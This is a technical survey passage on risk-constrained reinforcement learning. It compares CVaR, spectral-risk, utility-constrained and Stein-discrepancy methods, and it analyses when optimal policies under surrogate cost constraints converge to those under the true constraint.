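*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a limit on the mean lets a policy offset rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) adds that the safe runs may then be needlessly cautious. In its example, an agent can stop or continue at each step. Each time it continues, it earns a reward of 1 and uses 1 unit of a budget of 1.

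With γ = 0.99, the best policy without memory continues with probability 1/(1 + γ), or about 50%, and its mean cost is 1. About half of its runs earn nothing, a quarter use exactly the budget and a quarter exceed it. An agent that remembers its past cost can continue once and then stop, which uses exactly the budget in every run. Both policies have the same expected return and the same mean cost, so the expected-cost constraint does not favor the reliable one.

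The example shows that the mean is the wrong requirement for some problems, but it doesn't show which tail measure is the right one. A tail measure is still an average over a smaller set of runs, so it can hide rare, severe costs. Suppose the designer limits the mean cost of the worst 5% of runs to 5. A policy with a cost of 24 in 1% of runs and zero in the rest meets this limit, because the zero-cost runs in the tail bring its mean down to 4.8.

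The choice therefore depends on what the designer wants to prevent. If a regulator has set a maximum failure rate, the true constraint is the violation probability, and a tail measure is a surrogate for it. If a company has to hold reserves equal to its average loss in the worst 5% of years, the tail mean is the true constraint. An operator who pays a fleet's electricity bill needs to constrain only the mean cost.

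Moghimi and Ávila Pires also argue on practical grounds that stricter constraints on the tail can improve performance even when it is judged only by mean cost. The tail measure would then be a surrogate again, this time for the expected-cost constraint. Their experiments, described below, give this argument mixed support.

### Conditional value at risk

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 1 − α is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of runs. The table gives the CVaR for the policy in the running example, where the limit is 5.

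| Level | Runs in the tail | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | All runs | 0.1 |
| 95% | 1% cost 10, 4% cost nothing | 2 |
| 98% | 1% cost 10, 1% cost nothing | 5 |
| 99% | 1% cost 10 | 10 |

Raising the level removes the lowest-cost runs from the tail, so CVaR never falls. CVaR equals the mean at level 0 and approaches the largest possible cost as the level nears 100%. If the largest cost has probability q, CVaR first reaches it at level 1 − q. If the cost of 10 occurred once in a billion runs, CVaR at the 99% level would be only 0.000001. So no level below 100% reproduces the worst-case constraint for every policy.

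If the CVaR at level 1 − δ is at most d, then the violation probability P(C > d) is at most δ. If more than a fraction δ of runs had costs above d, the worst fraction δ would all have costs above d, and so their mean, which is the CVaR, would also exceed d. The converse is false, because the example policy has a violation probability of 1% but meets the CVaR constraint only when δ is at least 2%.

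Computing CVaR seems to require sorting the runs, but there is an equivalent formula that needs only an expectation and a search over one number b:

CVaR(C) = min over b of { b + E[max(0, C − b)]/α }.

The best b is the cost that separates the worst fraction α of runs from the rest. At the 95% level (α = 0.05), b = 0 gives 0.1/0.05 = 2 in the example, and b = 5 gives 5 + 0.05/0.05 = 6. Every b gives a value at or above the true CVaR, so a poor b can only make the algorithm too strict.

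### Optimized certainty equivalents, per step or per run

Replacing max(0, x)/α with another function g gives a family of measures called optimized certainty equivalents:

min over b of { b + E[g(C − b)] }.

One can think of b as a reserve the designer sets aside in advance and of g as the penalty on the difference between the cost and the reserve. For CVaR at the 95% level, g multiplies any cost above the reserve by 20 and is zero when the cost is below the reserve. With g(x) = x the result is the mean, and with g(x) = (exp(βx) − 1)/β it is the entropic risk.

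The formula can apply to the cumulative cost of a run or to the cost of a single step. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, choose the single step. They consider the cost at a random time T, where T = t has probability (1 − γ)γ^t, and limit the CVaR of that cost. For a fixed b, each step then has the modified cost

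b + max(0, c(s, a) − b)/α.

These modified costs add up over a run, so the agent doesn't need to remember its past cost, and any standard algorithm can update the policy. The zero-duality-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues also applies for each fixed b if the problem is strictly feasible. Lee and colleagues extend the result to the joint choice of policy and b by assuming strict feasibility throughout a region around the best b. This region is unknown in practice, and it is an open question whether strong duality holds without the assumption.

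The step-by-step version is easier to solve because it constrains the costs of individual steps rather than the total cost of a run. In an undiscounted example with 100-step runs, policy X has one step with cost 10 in every run, while policy Y has cost 10 at every step in 1% of runs and no cost in the others. Under both policies, 1% of all steps have cost 10, so the two score the same on every per-step measure. Yet the worst 1% of runs cost 10 each under X and 1,000 each under Y.

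Lee and colleagues consider the measure's sensitivity to harm far in the future an advantage. As α → 0, it tends to the worst cost at any step, however late. At ordinary values of α, late costs have little effect. With γ = 0.99, step 500 has a weight of about 0.00007, so a guaranteed cost of 10 at that step alone raises the CVaR at the 95% level (α = 0.05) by only 0.013.

If the cost is always 0 or 1, the per-step version adds nothing to an expected-cost constraint. When a fraction x of steps are unsafe, the mean cost is x and the CVaR is x/α, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting the CVaR to some c below 1 is therefore the same as limiting the mean cost to cα.

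This affects how to interpret the Safety Gymnasium experiments, in which Lee and colleagues alternated between training a policy with PPO and adjusting λ and b by gradient steps. They added random noise to the actions to create risk. In four navigation tasks, the constrained quantity was 0 or 1 at each step. The table gives averages over the last ten episodes.

| Task | Unconstrained PPO: reward / cost | CVaR constraint: reward / cost |
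|---|---|---|
| Button | 24.3 / 151 | 2.6 / 0 |
| Circle | 60.2 / 207 | 39.2 / 0 |
| Goal | 21.9 / 45 | 13.6 / 0 |
| Push | 0.9 / 38 | 2.4 / 0 |

Ten episodes without a cost are consistent with a violation probability as high as 26%. The speed-limit tasks test the tail measure better, because speed varies continuously. In those tasks, b settled at the matching upper quantile of the trained agent's speed, as the formula predicts. Training took 5 to 18 million steps and required tuning the step sizes for λ and b.

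The convergence theorem guarantees an approximately stationary point, with an error that depends partly on how far each trained policy is from optimal. When gradient estimates are noisy, the bound on the number of iterations grows as ε⁻⁸, so halving the tolerance ε multiplies the bound by 256.

### Spectral-risk policy optimisation

Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, keep the constraint on the whole run and allow the designer to weight different parts of the tail differently. If F⁻¹(u) is the cost at quantile u, a spectral risk measure is

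∫ F⁻¹(u) σ(u) du, with u from 0 to 1,

where σ is a non-negative weight that never decreases with u and integrates to 1. CVaR gives equal weight to every quantile above its level and none to the rest. Another choice, which Kim and colleagues call Pow, raises u to a power, so that the weight increases smoothly towards the worst outcomes. At the 95% level, Pow gives 1.8 in the running example and CVaR gives 2.

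Their algorithm, spectral-risk-constrained policy optimization (SRCPO), approximates σ by a staircase with M steps. The risk is then the minimum, over M − 1 positions b_j, of a constant plus the mean of a piecewise-linear function of C. CVaR needs only one position, the b in the formula above. For a smooth σ, the approximation error is at most C_max σ(1)/((1 − γ)M), where C_max is here the largest cost of one time step. With C_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and Pow at the 75% level, this bound is 400/M. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would therefore take 400 steps in the staircase and a search over 399 positions.

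SRCPO solves two problems at once:

- For fixed positions, it looks for the best policy. The state includes the cost so far and the current discount. When the policy meets its constraints, the update mainly raises the return, and otherwise it mainly lowers the cost.
- To choose the positions, it keeps a probability distribution over them and shifts probability towards those whose policies have a high return and little or no excess cost.

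For finite sets of augmented states, actions and positions, Kim and colleagues prove that the policies and the distribution converge to an optimum. They describe this as the first such guarantee for reinforcement learning with risk constraints, since earlier methods for CVaR reached only local optima. The proof assumes exact gradients, suitably shrinking step sizes and, for each choice of positions, a policy that strictly satisfies the constraint. The last condition fails for some positions in the search range. For example, with CVaR and a limit of 5, no policy can strictly satisfy the constraint when b is 5 or more, because the bound is never below b.

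The experiments used neural networks and five random seeds. In four Safety Gymnasium tasks, a simulated point or car had to reach a goal or press a button without collisions. In other tasks, two-legged and four-legged robots had to follow a target speed under constraints on balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts. With CVaR at the 75% level, SRCPO had the highest reward in every task among the methods that met their limits. Kim and colleagues think this is because only their method guarantees optimality. But to make the comparison fair, they removed the past cost from the networks' inputs, so the tested version lacked the memory that the theorem requires. Meeting a limit at the 75% level also still allows up to 25% of runs to exceed it.

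One competitor, WCSAC-Dist, earned more reward in Safety Gymnasium but exceeded the limits. It averages the risk calculated separately for each state, which understates the risk across all runs. If half of all runs start in a hard room and have a cost of 10, and the other half have a cost of 0, the average of the separate risks is 5, while the worst 25% of runs have a cost of 10.

Kim and colleagues also compared risk measures at risk levels that gave similar average costs. CVaR left the widest gap between the median cost and the 99th percentile, because it gives the very worst runs no more weight than the rest of the tail. Choosing between CVaR and Pow, like choosing the risk level, is therefore a decision about which harm matters.

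### Utility-constrained policies

Moghimi and Ávila Pires constrain the mean excess over the budget:

E[max(0, C − d)] ≤ 0.

This is presented as a risk-sensitive constraint that penalises large overshoots more than small ones. However, because the excess is never negative, it is equivalent to the worst-case constraint, and so does correspond to a true constraint. The excess affects only how the algorithm comes to satisfy that constraint.

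In practice, a small tolerance ε on the mean excess introduces a tail preference. If the mean excess is at most ε, setting b = d in the CVaR formula shows that the CVaR at level 1 − α is at most d + ε/α for every α. The tolerance also allows the multiplier to fall. Without it, no policy could satisfy the constraint strictly, so the multiplier could only rise. On CarGoal, a task where a simulated car has to reach goals, the agent earned a return of 13.3 with a budget of 0 and no tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, its return rose to 28.4 and its mean cost rose from 0.8 to 1.8.

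The algorithm, utility-constrained policies (UCP), includes the cost so far, minus the budget, in the state. Its critic estimates 100 quantiles of the future cost instead of only the mean. For each candidate action, the algorithm adds these quantiles to the cost so far, averages the excess over the budget and subtracts the result, times a multiplier λ, from the expected return. Training episodes start with random budgets between 0 and 30, and each budget has its own λ. As with Sauté RL, a user can then change the budget without retraining.

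An ablation on CarGoal separates the effect of the constraint from the effects of the other components. All agents had a budget of 25, and the results come from five training runs with 1,000 episodes each.

| Constraint and training | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess, random budgets (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess, fixed budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
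| Mean, random budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Mean, fixed budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Mean, no past cost in the state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

Constraining the excess made violations much rarer and smaller, with a modest loss of return, but did not come close to satisfying the stated constraint. UCP's mean excess was about 0.6 (0.094 × 6.4), while its tolerance was one millionth.

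All three agents with a mean constraint stayed within the average budget of 25 and earned more reward than UCP, so the table does not support the argument that a stricter constraint also helps under the mean criterion. On some other tasks, UCP did better than its mean-constrained variants.

On the benchmark, UCP matched or outperformed existing methods on six speed-limit tasks and beat them on all 16 navigation tasks. Much of this advantage probably does not come from the constraint. On CarGoal, the simplest agent in the table exceeds 29.1, the best earlier return that Moghimi and Ávila Pires cite. Like UCP, that agent has the quantile critic and learns from ten-step sequences of experience. Moghimi and Ávila Pires say that these features may explain part of the gap. They also acknowledge that they have no optimality guarantee for UCP and no theoretical reason for leaving the past cost undiscounted,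 though this worked better than discounting it.

### SteinGate and a reference distribution

Chemingui and colleagues let the designer describe acceptable behaviour with a distribution of costs. They rescale each run's cost C to x = min(C/d, 1) and require E[h(x)] ≤ ε, where h is a non-decreasing risk function with values between 0 and 1. Estimating this mean directly is unreliable when violations are rare, so their method, SteinGate, compares recent runs with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. The reference has some probability of zero cost, some probability of a violation and a smooth density p in between.

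The comparison uses an identity due to the statistician Charles Stein. For a smooth function f such that p · f vanishes at both ends of the interval,

E_p[f′(x) + f(x) · (log p)′(x)] = 0,

because the expression inside the brackets, multiplied by p, is the derivative of p · f. If the policy's costs follow another distribution, this average is no longer zero for some f. The Stein discrepancy D is the largest average that any f of limited size can produce. An algorithm can estimate it from sampled costs and the known formula for p, without fitting a model to the policy's costs. By choosing f so that the bracket equals h(x) minus its mean under p, one can also show that the policy's risk exceeds the reference risk by at most a constant times D.

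Let a₀ and a₁ be the shares of runs with zero cost and with a violation, and let a₀* and a₁* be the reference values. SteinGate calculates

U = E_ref[h] + λ · (max(0, a₀* − a₀) + max(0, a₁ − a₁*) + (1 − a₀ − a₁) · D).

If the reference allows 1% violations and 2 of 16 recent runs break the limit, the violation term alone is 0.125 − 0.01 = 0.115. When U is at most ε, the next update raises the reward. Otherwise, updates only reduce cost until U is back to ε or below. The parameter λ sets how strict this test is and does not trade reward against cost within an update.

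Chemingui and colleagues prove that an update keeps the risk within ε with high probability if λ is large enough relative to the change in the policy. The required λ is inversely proportional to a lower estimate of the total discrepancy, so it grows without limit as the policy approaches the reference, unless the updates shrink too. Their formula for the estimated certificate uses D² where the bound requires D, so the certificate can understate the risk. For example, when D is 0.1, the formula uses 0.01.

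With d = 5, the rescaling also maps costs of both 6 and 6,000 to 1, so SteinGate constrains how often runs approach or exceed the limit but not how far they exceed it. Chemingui and colleagues motivate the method with catastrophic tail events, but its constraint is closer to a smoothed violation probability than to CVaR.

SteinGate and its competitors trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. SteinGate used CPO, one of the competitors, for its updates. Another competitor, EVO, fits a statistical model to the highest costs. The table gives the share of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training, and the average return of those episodes.

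| Task | CPO: share / return | EVO: share / return | SteinGate: share / return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 26% / 19.2 | 98.8% / 3.7 | 98.7% / 9.8 |
| Car Goal | 26% / 22.9 | 99.7% / 3.2 | 99.8% / 12.7 |
| Point Circle | 78% / 47.2 | 99.0% / 44.3 | 99.2% / 46.2 |
| Car Circle | 58% / 18.2 | 99.5% / 15.6 | 99.7% / 16.8 |

SteinGate was about as safe as EVO and achieved higher reward on every task. CPO had low shares of episodes within the limit partly because it constrains the mean cost, which allows many individual episodes to exceed the limit.

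The reference distribution is a preference in the sense of the opening argument. Chemingui and colleagues describe it as a safety specification rather than an estimate of what the best safe policy would do. When they switched on Point Goal from a density with a mean of 29% of the limit to one with a mean of 9%, the costs changed little but the return fell.

They also varied the number of cost samples per update between 8 and 32 on Car Goal, and report that the policy remained safe with as few as 8. Such small samples contain little direct evidence about rare violations. If 5% of runs break the limit, 8 runs have a 66% chance of including none. In that case, the certificate can respond only to changes in the costs below the limit.

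## When convergence of the cost implies convergence of the policy

Most of the limits given so far, such as the entropic risk tending to the mean as β → 0, describe the cost of one fixed policy. They don't guarantee that the best policy under a surrogate approaches the best policy under the true constraint. Training can produce a different policy at each parameter setting, and the surrogate at that setting may still be inaccurate for that policy.

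### Senses of convergence

Let G(π) be the quantity that the true constraint limits, such as the mean cost, and let G_n(π) be the surrogate at the nth parameter setting in a series. The true constraint is G(π) ≤ d, and the surrogate constraint is G_n(π) ≤ d. For a violation probability, the limit is δ instead of d. F and F_n are the sets of policies that satisfy the true and surrogate constraints, respectively. J* is the best return in F, and π_n is a policy with the best return in F_n. A surrogate can converge in several senses.

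| What converges | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cost of one policy (pointwise) | G_n(π) → G(π) for each fixed π |
| Cost of all policies together (uniform) | The largest difference between G_n(π) and G(π) over all policies tends to zero |
| Feasible sets | Every limit of policies from the sets F_n lies in F, and every policy in F is the limit of policies from the sets F_n |
| Optimal values | J(π_n) → J* |
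| Optimal policies | Every limit point of the policies π_n is optimal for the true problem |
| Gradients | ∇G_n → ∇G near the policies that the algorithm visits |

A limit point is the limit of some subsequence. For example, if two routes are equally good, the policies π_n may alternate between them forever, and both routes are limit points.

Pointwise convergence of the surrogate cost does not guarantee that the best policy converges. Suppose an algorithm clips the cost of each run at n so that rare, very large costs do not destabilise training. The agent can choose a safe plan with no reward or cost, or any of the risky plans k = 1, 2, 3, .... Plan k has reward 1, and it costs 10k with probability 1/k and nothing otherwise. Every risky plan has a mean cost of 10, so with a limit of 5 the best policy uses a risky plan in half of its runs, for a return of 0.5. Clipping no longer affects plan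 k once n reaches 10k, so the surrogate converges to the true cost for every plan. But at n = 1,000, plan 200 has a clipped mean cost of exactly 5, so the agent can use it in every run for a return of 1. The same is possible at any larger n, because every plan with k of at least n/5 has a clipped mean cost within the limit. The best policy under the surrogate therefore always has a true mean cost of 10, twice the limit.

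Even uniform convergence of the constraint is not enough. Royset (2020), in *Set-Convergence and Its Application*, gives an example that amounts to making x as large as possible subject to

(x − 1)²(x + 1) ≤ 0.

The permitted values are x = 1 and every x ≤ −1, so the best value is 1. Adding 1/n to the left side of the constraint changes it by the same small amount everywhere, but x = 1 then violates the constraint for every n, and the best value drops to just below −1.

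The robot that could pass an obstacle on the left for a return of 5 or on the right for 8 can face the same problem. If the gap on the right is so narrow that only one steering angle meets the cost limit, and with no margin, any surrogate that slightly overstates the cost excludes that angle. The best return then falls from 8 to 5, however small the error.

### A sufficient condition

The following assumptions rule out these failures:

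- The set of policies is compact, which means that every sequence of policies has a subsequence converging to a policy in the set.
- The return J, the true cost G and each surrogate G_n are continuous functions of the policy.
- The surrogate converges uniformly. Write ε_n for the largest difference between G_n and G over all policies, so that ε_n → 0.
- At least one policy satisfies the true constraint, and every policy that does is the limit of strictly feasible policies, which have G(π) < d.

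The optimal values then converge to J*, and every limit point of the surrogate-optimal policies is optimal for the true problem. The proof has four steps:

1. Take an optimal policy for the true problem and any small η > 0. Because strictly feasible policies come arbitrarily close to it and J is continuous, some strictly feasible policy π′ has a return of at least J* − η.
2. Once ε_n is smaller than the slack d − G(π′), the policy π′ also satisfies the surrogate constraint, since G_n(π′) ≤ G(π′) + ε_n ≤ d. The best return under the surrogate is then at least J* − η.
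3. The surrogate-optimal policy has G_n(π_n) ≤ d, so its true cost is at most d + ε_n. By compactness, some subsequence of these policies converges to a policy π̄. Continuity gives G(π̄) ≤ d, so π̄ satisfies the true constraint and J(π̄) ≤ J*.
4. Step 2 gives J(π̄) ≥ J* − η for every η > 0, so J(π̄) = J*. The same reasoning applies to any convergent subsequence. If the returns J(π_n) did not converge to J*, some subsequence would stay a fixed distance away, but compactness would give it a further subsequence whose returns tend to J*.

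Such results are well established for constrained decision processes. Alvarez-Mena and Hernández-Lerma (2002), in *Convergence of the optimal values of constrained Markov control processes*, give conditions under which the optimal values converge to that of the limiting problem and limit points of optimal policies are optimal for it, even with unbounded costs. According to *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018), the earlier results known to its author cover only the optimal values. The paper shows how to use a simplified model to compute policies whose costs in the original model approach those of an optimal policy.

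Step 1 needs strictly feasible policies only near one optimal policy. *Solving Chance-Constrained Problems via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation* (2019) makes the same assumption for a chance constraint. Assuming only that a strictly feasible policy exists somewhere is weaker, as Royset's example shows. There, x = −2 is strictly feasible because the left side of the constraint is −9, but this does not provide strictly feasible points near x = 1.

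When the constraint limits mean cost and the agent can randomise between whole policies, it is enough that one strictly feasible policy exists. Suppose that π satisfies the constraint and a safer policy π₀ has mean cost d − m, where m > 0. If the agent picks π₀ with probability w at the start of each run and π otherwise, its mean cost is at most d − wm. As w → 0, these strictly feasible mixtures approach π. The robot at the narrow gap could therefore take the left route in 1% of runs to bring its mean cost below the limit. This would not help under a worst-case constraint, because a mixture's worst case is the worse of the two policies' worst cases.

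With several constraints, a single policy must satisfy all of them with some slack. In another of Royset's examples, one requirement permits values from −1 to −1/n and another permits values from 1/n to 1. As n grows, each range converges to an interval that includes zero, but no value satisfies both requirements for any n. The same could happen to a robot that has to move at exactly the maximum safe speed to finish on time. If the surrogates for safety and punctuality are both slightly too strict, no speed satisfies both.

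The direction of the surrogate's error also affects which assumptions are necessary. If the surrogate is conservative, step 2 needs slack, but every policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint also satisfies the true one. If the surrogate never overstates the cost, the true optimum satisfies the surrogate constraint for every n, so step 2 needs no slack. Loosening the surrogate's limit to d + ε_n also removes the need for slack, because every policy in F then satisfies the surrogate constraint. The surrogate-optimal policy's true cost then exceeds d by at most 2ε_n, which tends to zero.

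Royset suggests a penalty instead of a fixed loosening. If the surrogate's error is at most α and the penalty per unit of violation is θ, then θ has to grow to rule out true violations, while θα has to tend to zero so that the penalty stays small for a policy that only appears to violate the limit. In the example with x, α = 0.0001 and θ = 100 give a solution of about 1.0025, close to the correct value of 1.

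The theorem doesn't imply that every optimal policy is a limit point of the surrogate-optimal policies. In the example from Moghimi and Ávila Pires, an agent can use exactly its budget of 1 in every run or use a random amount with mean 1. Both policies have the same expected return, and both are optimal under an expected-cost constraint. The reliable policy has an entropic risk of 1 for every β, but the random policy has a higher risk for every β > 0 and so violates the surrogate constraint. The surrogate-optimal policies can therefore converge to the reliable policy as β → 0, but they never include the random one.

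### The rate for entropic risk as β → 0

For costs between 0 and M, the entropic risk exceeds the mean by at most βM²/8, whatever the policy. This uniform bound makes it possible to calculate how much return the surrogate can lose. Let π* be optimal under the expected-cost constraint, and let π₀ again be a safer policy with mean cost d − m. If the agent picks π₀ with probability w at the start of each run and π* otherwise, the entropic risk of this mixture is at most

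d − wm + βM²/8.

The mixture therefore satisfies the surrogate constraint when

w = (βM²/8)/m,

provided that this is at most 1. Its return is (1 − w)J* + wJ(π₀), which is below J* by w(J* − J(π₀)). The best policy under the surrogate does at least as well. It also satisfies the expected-cost constraint, because the entropic risk is never below the mean, so it cannot do better than J*. The loss is therefore at most a fraction w of the range of returns.

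With M = 10 and m = 1, the fraction is 12.5% at β = 0.01 and 1.25% at β = 0.001. For β ≥ 0.08, w is at least 1 and the bound is uninformative. With M = 100 and m = 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1.25% requires β ≤ 0.00001.

The bound is nearly exact in the one-step problem used earlier, where the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, the risky action has reward 1 and cost 10, and the cost limit is 5. The safe action leaves a margin of m = 5 and the best return is 0.5, so the bound says the loss is at most 1.25β. The true loss is 0.5 − 1/(1 + exp(5β)), which is 0.1225 at β = 0.1, compared with a bound of 0.125. So no general bound of this form can have a better rate or a smaller constant.

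The same argument works for any conservative surrogate that exceeds the mean cost by at most ε under every policy, and limits the loss to a fraction ε/m. For the CVaR of the worst fraction α of runs, ε is (1 − α)M, because the mean cost is at least α times the CVaR and the CVaR is at most M. For the power surrogate E[C^p]^(1/p), the inequality C^p ≤ M^(p−1) · C gives an ε of about (p − 1)M/e when p is close to 1, where e ≈ 2.718. The table gives the settings that guarantee each loss when M = 10 and m = 1.

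| Surrogate | Loss of at most 12.5% | Loss of at most 1.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
| CVaR of the worst fraction α | α = 0.9875 | α = 0.99875 |
| Power of the cost | p = 1.034 | p = 1.0034 |

All these settings are close to an ordinary limit on the mean, because the guarantee has to hold for the worst-case cost distribution. If costs vary less, a designer could often use a larger β and still lose little return.

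A linear rate is also typical in convex optimisation. *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* (2021) proves that, with strict feasibility and convex constraints, the optimal values of tightened problems converge to the original optimum. If the objective is also Lipschitz (its slope is bounded), the error is at most proportional to the amount of tightening. Dal Torrione and colleagues proved the linear rate for their ramp without requiring convexity.

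### A limit of zero

As noted earlier, a limit of zero on a cost that is never negative rules out strict feasibility. A surrogate that is always positive then fails completely. The softplus function

(1/k) log(1 + exp(kC))

is a smooth replacement for a non-negative cost C, and it exceeds C by at most log(2)/k. At k = 1,000 this error is below 0.0007. But even a run with no cost scores log(2)/k, so no policy can have an average softplus of zero or less. The surrogate converges uniformly, yet its feasible set is empty for every k.

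Li and colleagues proved that the return under their augmented-Lagrangian surrogate converges as ρ → ∞. They suggest that a softplus or sigmoid could replace the positive part of the cost in their constraint, but with a limit of zero, no policy could satisfy the resulting constraint. For the softplus, raising the limit to log(2)/k fixes this exactly, because a policy then satisfies the constraint only if its cost is zero with probability one. Raising it to 2 log(2)/k allows a mean cost of at most log(3)/k. Entropic risk, CVaR and powers of the cost avoid this particular failure, since they equal zero when the cost is always zero.

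### Costs exactly at the limit

In the earlier speed governor example, the sigmoid and the ramp converged to the wrong violation probability because many runs had a cost exactly at the limit. The same error can change the best policy. Suppose a car drives fast in a fraction x of runs and earns a reward of 1 in each of them. A governor holds the speed at exactly the limit of 5 in 99% of fast runs, but in the other 1% it fails and the speed reaches 10. Slow runs have no reward and no cost. The violation probability is 0.01x, so at δ = 5% the car can drive fast in every run, for a return of 1. If the limit were 4.99, the violation probability would be x, and the best return would be 0.05.

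As the smoothing width τ tends to zero, the average sigmoid tends to 0.505x and the average ramp to x, so the best returns under these surrogates tend to 0.099 and 0.05, respectively, instead of 1. Reducing τ does not close either gap, even though the set of policies is compact and some policies have costs well below δ.

*A stochastic approximation method for approximating the efficient frontier* (2018) points out that no conservative smooth function can converge to the indicator everywhere. Such a function must be at least 1 at every cost above the limit, so by continuity it must also be at least 1 at the limit, where the indicator is 0. Smooth functions that understate the indicator can converge to it at every cost, including the limit.

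The outcome is different if the designer can adjust the governor's speed θ. Suppose the car always drives fast and its return is θ. The violation probability jumps from 1% to 100% as θ passes 5, so no sequence of continuous surrogates can converge to it uniformly. But the sigmoid constraint at δ = 5% permits speeds up to about 5 − 3.2τ, which tends to the true optimum of 5 as τ goes to 0. The theorem's assumptions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

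The optimum exists in this example because a speed of exactly 5 does not count as a violation. If it did, every speed below 5 would be permissible but 5 would not, and there would be no best policy to find. The 2018 paper proves more generally that the violation probability is lower semicontinuous, which means it can jump down at the limit of a sequence of policies but not up. So if every policy in a convergent sequence has violation probability at most δ, the limit does too.

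### One worst case for every policy

As β → ∞, the entropic risk tends to the worst-case cost, which does not depend on how likely the worst outcome is. Many learned policies give every action a positive probability. If one action can cause a disaster, all such policies have the same worst case, so a worst-case constraint permits either all of them or none.

Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 10 in one run in a million and no cost otherwise, and the limit is 5. Its entropic risk depends strongly on β.

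| β | Entropic risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 3.09 |
| 3 | 5.39 |
| 10 | 8.62 |

The policy satisfies the surrogate constraint up to β ≈ 2.76 and violates it at higher values. If exploration gives the disastrous outcome a probability of at least one in a million under every available policy, this policy is the safest. No policy can then satisfy the worst-case constraint, although training at β = 2 would have found one that appeared to meet the limit comfortably. That policy is acceptable only if the designer can tolerate one disaster in a million runs.

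If the set includes a policy with no chance of disaster, the best policies can converge even though the entropic risk does not converge uniformly. Raising β never lowers the entropic risk, so the set of permissible policies can only shrink. It always contains the policies that meet the worst-case constraint, so the best return never falls below J*. Any limit point of the best policies satisfies the entropic-risk constraint for every β, and therefore the worst-case constraint. This argument needs a compact set of policies, continuous returns and entropic risks, and at least one policy that meets the worst-case constraint, but it doesn't need slack.

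*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) uses a similar monotone argument for minimising a discounted cost. If the cost of each step rises to a limit, as it does when a penalty grows, the minimum total cost rises to the minimum under the limiting cost.

The compactness requirement can fail for neural networks. A network with a softmax output, which turns scores into positive probabilities, gives an action zero probability only in the limit of infinite scores. As β grows, the best policies approach a safe limit that no network with finite scores can represent exactly. Each of these policies therefore violates the worst-case constraint unless the designer removes the remaining randomness at deployment.

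### Why local optimisation can miss the limit

The theorem describes globally optimal policies, while most algorithms make small changes to one policy. In a variant of the earlier robot example, the left route past the obstacle has a return of 5 and no cost. The right route has a return of 8 and a wide enough gap, but incurs a cost of 10 in 1% of runs. At β = 1, the right route's entropic risk is 5.4, which exceeds the limit of 5, so the robot learns to go left. At β = 0.5, the risk falls to 1.8 and the right route becomes the best choice. But small turns towards it still lower the return, so as β → 0 the robot stays on the left with a return of 5, while the optimal value converges to 8.

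An inaccurate gradient can also stop the search where the true problem has no stationary point. Royset (2022), in *Consistent Approximations in Composite Optimization*, notes that even uniform convergence of the objective does not make stationary points converge. For example, suppose that the true cost is θ and the surrogate is

θ + (1/n) sin(n²θ).

At n = 10, the surrogate is always within 0.1 of the true cost, but its slope varies between −9 and 11, while the true slope is 1 everywhere. An algorithm that minimises the surrogate can stop at any of its many local minima. As n grows, the error shrinks but the slopes get steeper. Royset therefore requires the optimality conditions to converge as well as the minimisation problems, and calls approximations that meet both requirements consistent.

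Some surrogates do have convergent gradients, as SPIL's function does under the conditions described earlier. For the entropic risk, the gradient is

∇Ent_β(C) = E[ ((exp(βC) − 1)/β) · Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ] / E[exp(βC)].

As β → 0, the fraction (exp(βC) − 1)/β tends to C and the denominator tends to 1, so the limit is the ordinary gradient of the mean cost. The convergence is uniform if the costs and the sum of the ∇ log π terms are bounded. The false dips disappear in the limit, but the robot's left route is also a stationary point of the true problem, so correct gradients do not help the robot leave it.

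An algorithm may even converge to a policy that violates the constraint. The quadratic surrogates of Yu and colleagues lead to stationary points, which may violate the constraint when the initial policy does. For example, if the limit is 5 and the mean cost has a local minimum of 7, the algorithm can stop at that minimum although a distant policy has a cost of 2. Their theorem excludes such points by assumption. They suggest starting from several initial policies, since reaching a feasible policy once is enough.

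The experiment involved controlling a linear system with 15 state variables and a quadratic cost. The algorithm started over the limit and found a feasible policy in every run. Over 50 repetitions, it reached nearly the same final value as a Lagrangian method. It took about 600 iterations on average to come within 0.02% of its minimum, compared with about 5,500 for the Lagrangian method. But this task is a weak test of whether the algorithm avoids poor local optima, because ordinary policy-gradient methods find the global optimum of the unconstrained version.

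Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove global convergence under assumptions that exclude poor stationary points. They require the Lagrangian to have a saddle point, which implies that the duality gap is zero. They also require a condition called gradient domination. For every policy and multiplier,

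‖gradient of the Lagrangian‖^ψ ≥ a · (distance from its best value) − b,

where ψ is between 1 and 2, a > 0 and b ≥ 0. At a stationary point the left side is zero, so the Lagrangian is within b/a of its best value. If b is zero, every stationary point is globally optimal for that multiplier. In the example with the obstacle, a multiplier of zero leaves a gap of 3 between the left and right routes, so the condition can hold only if b/a is at least 3. The theorem would then allow the robot to stay on the left.

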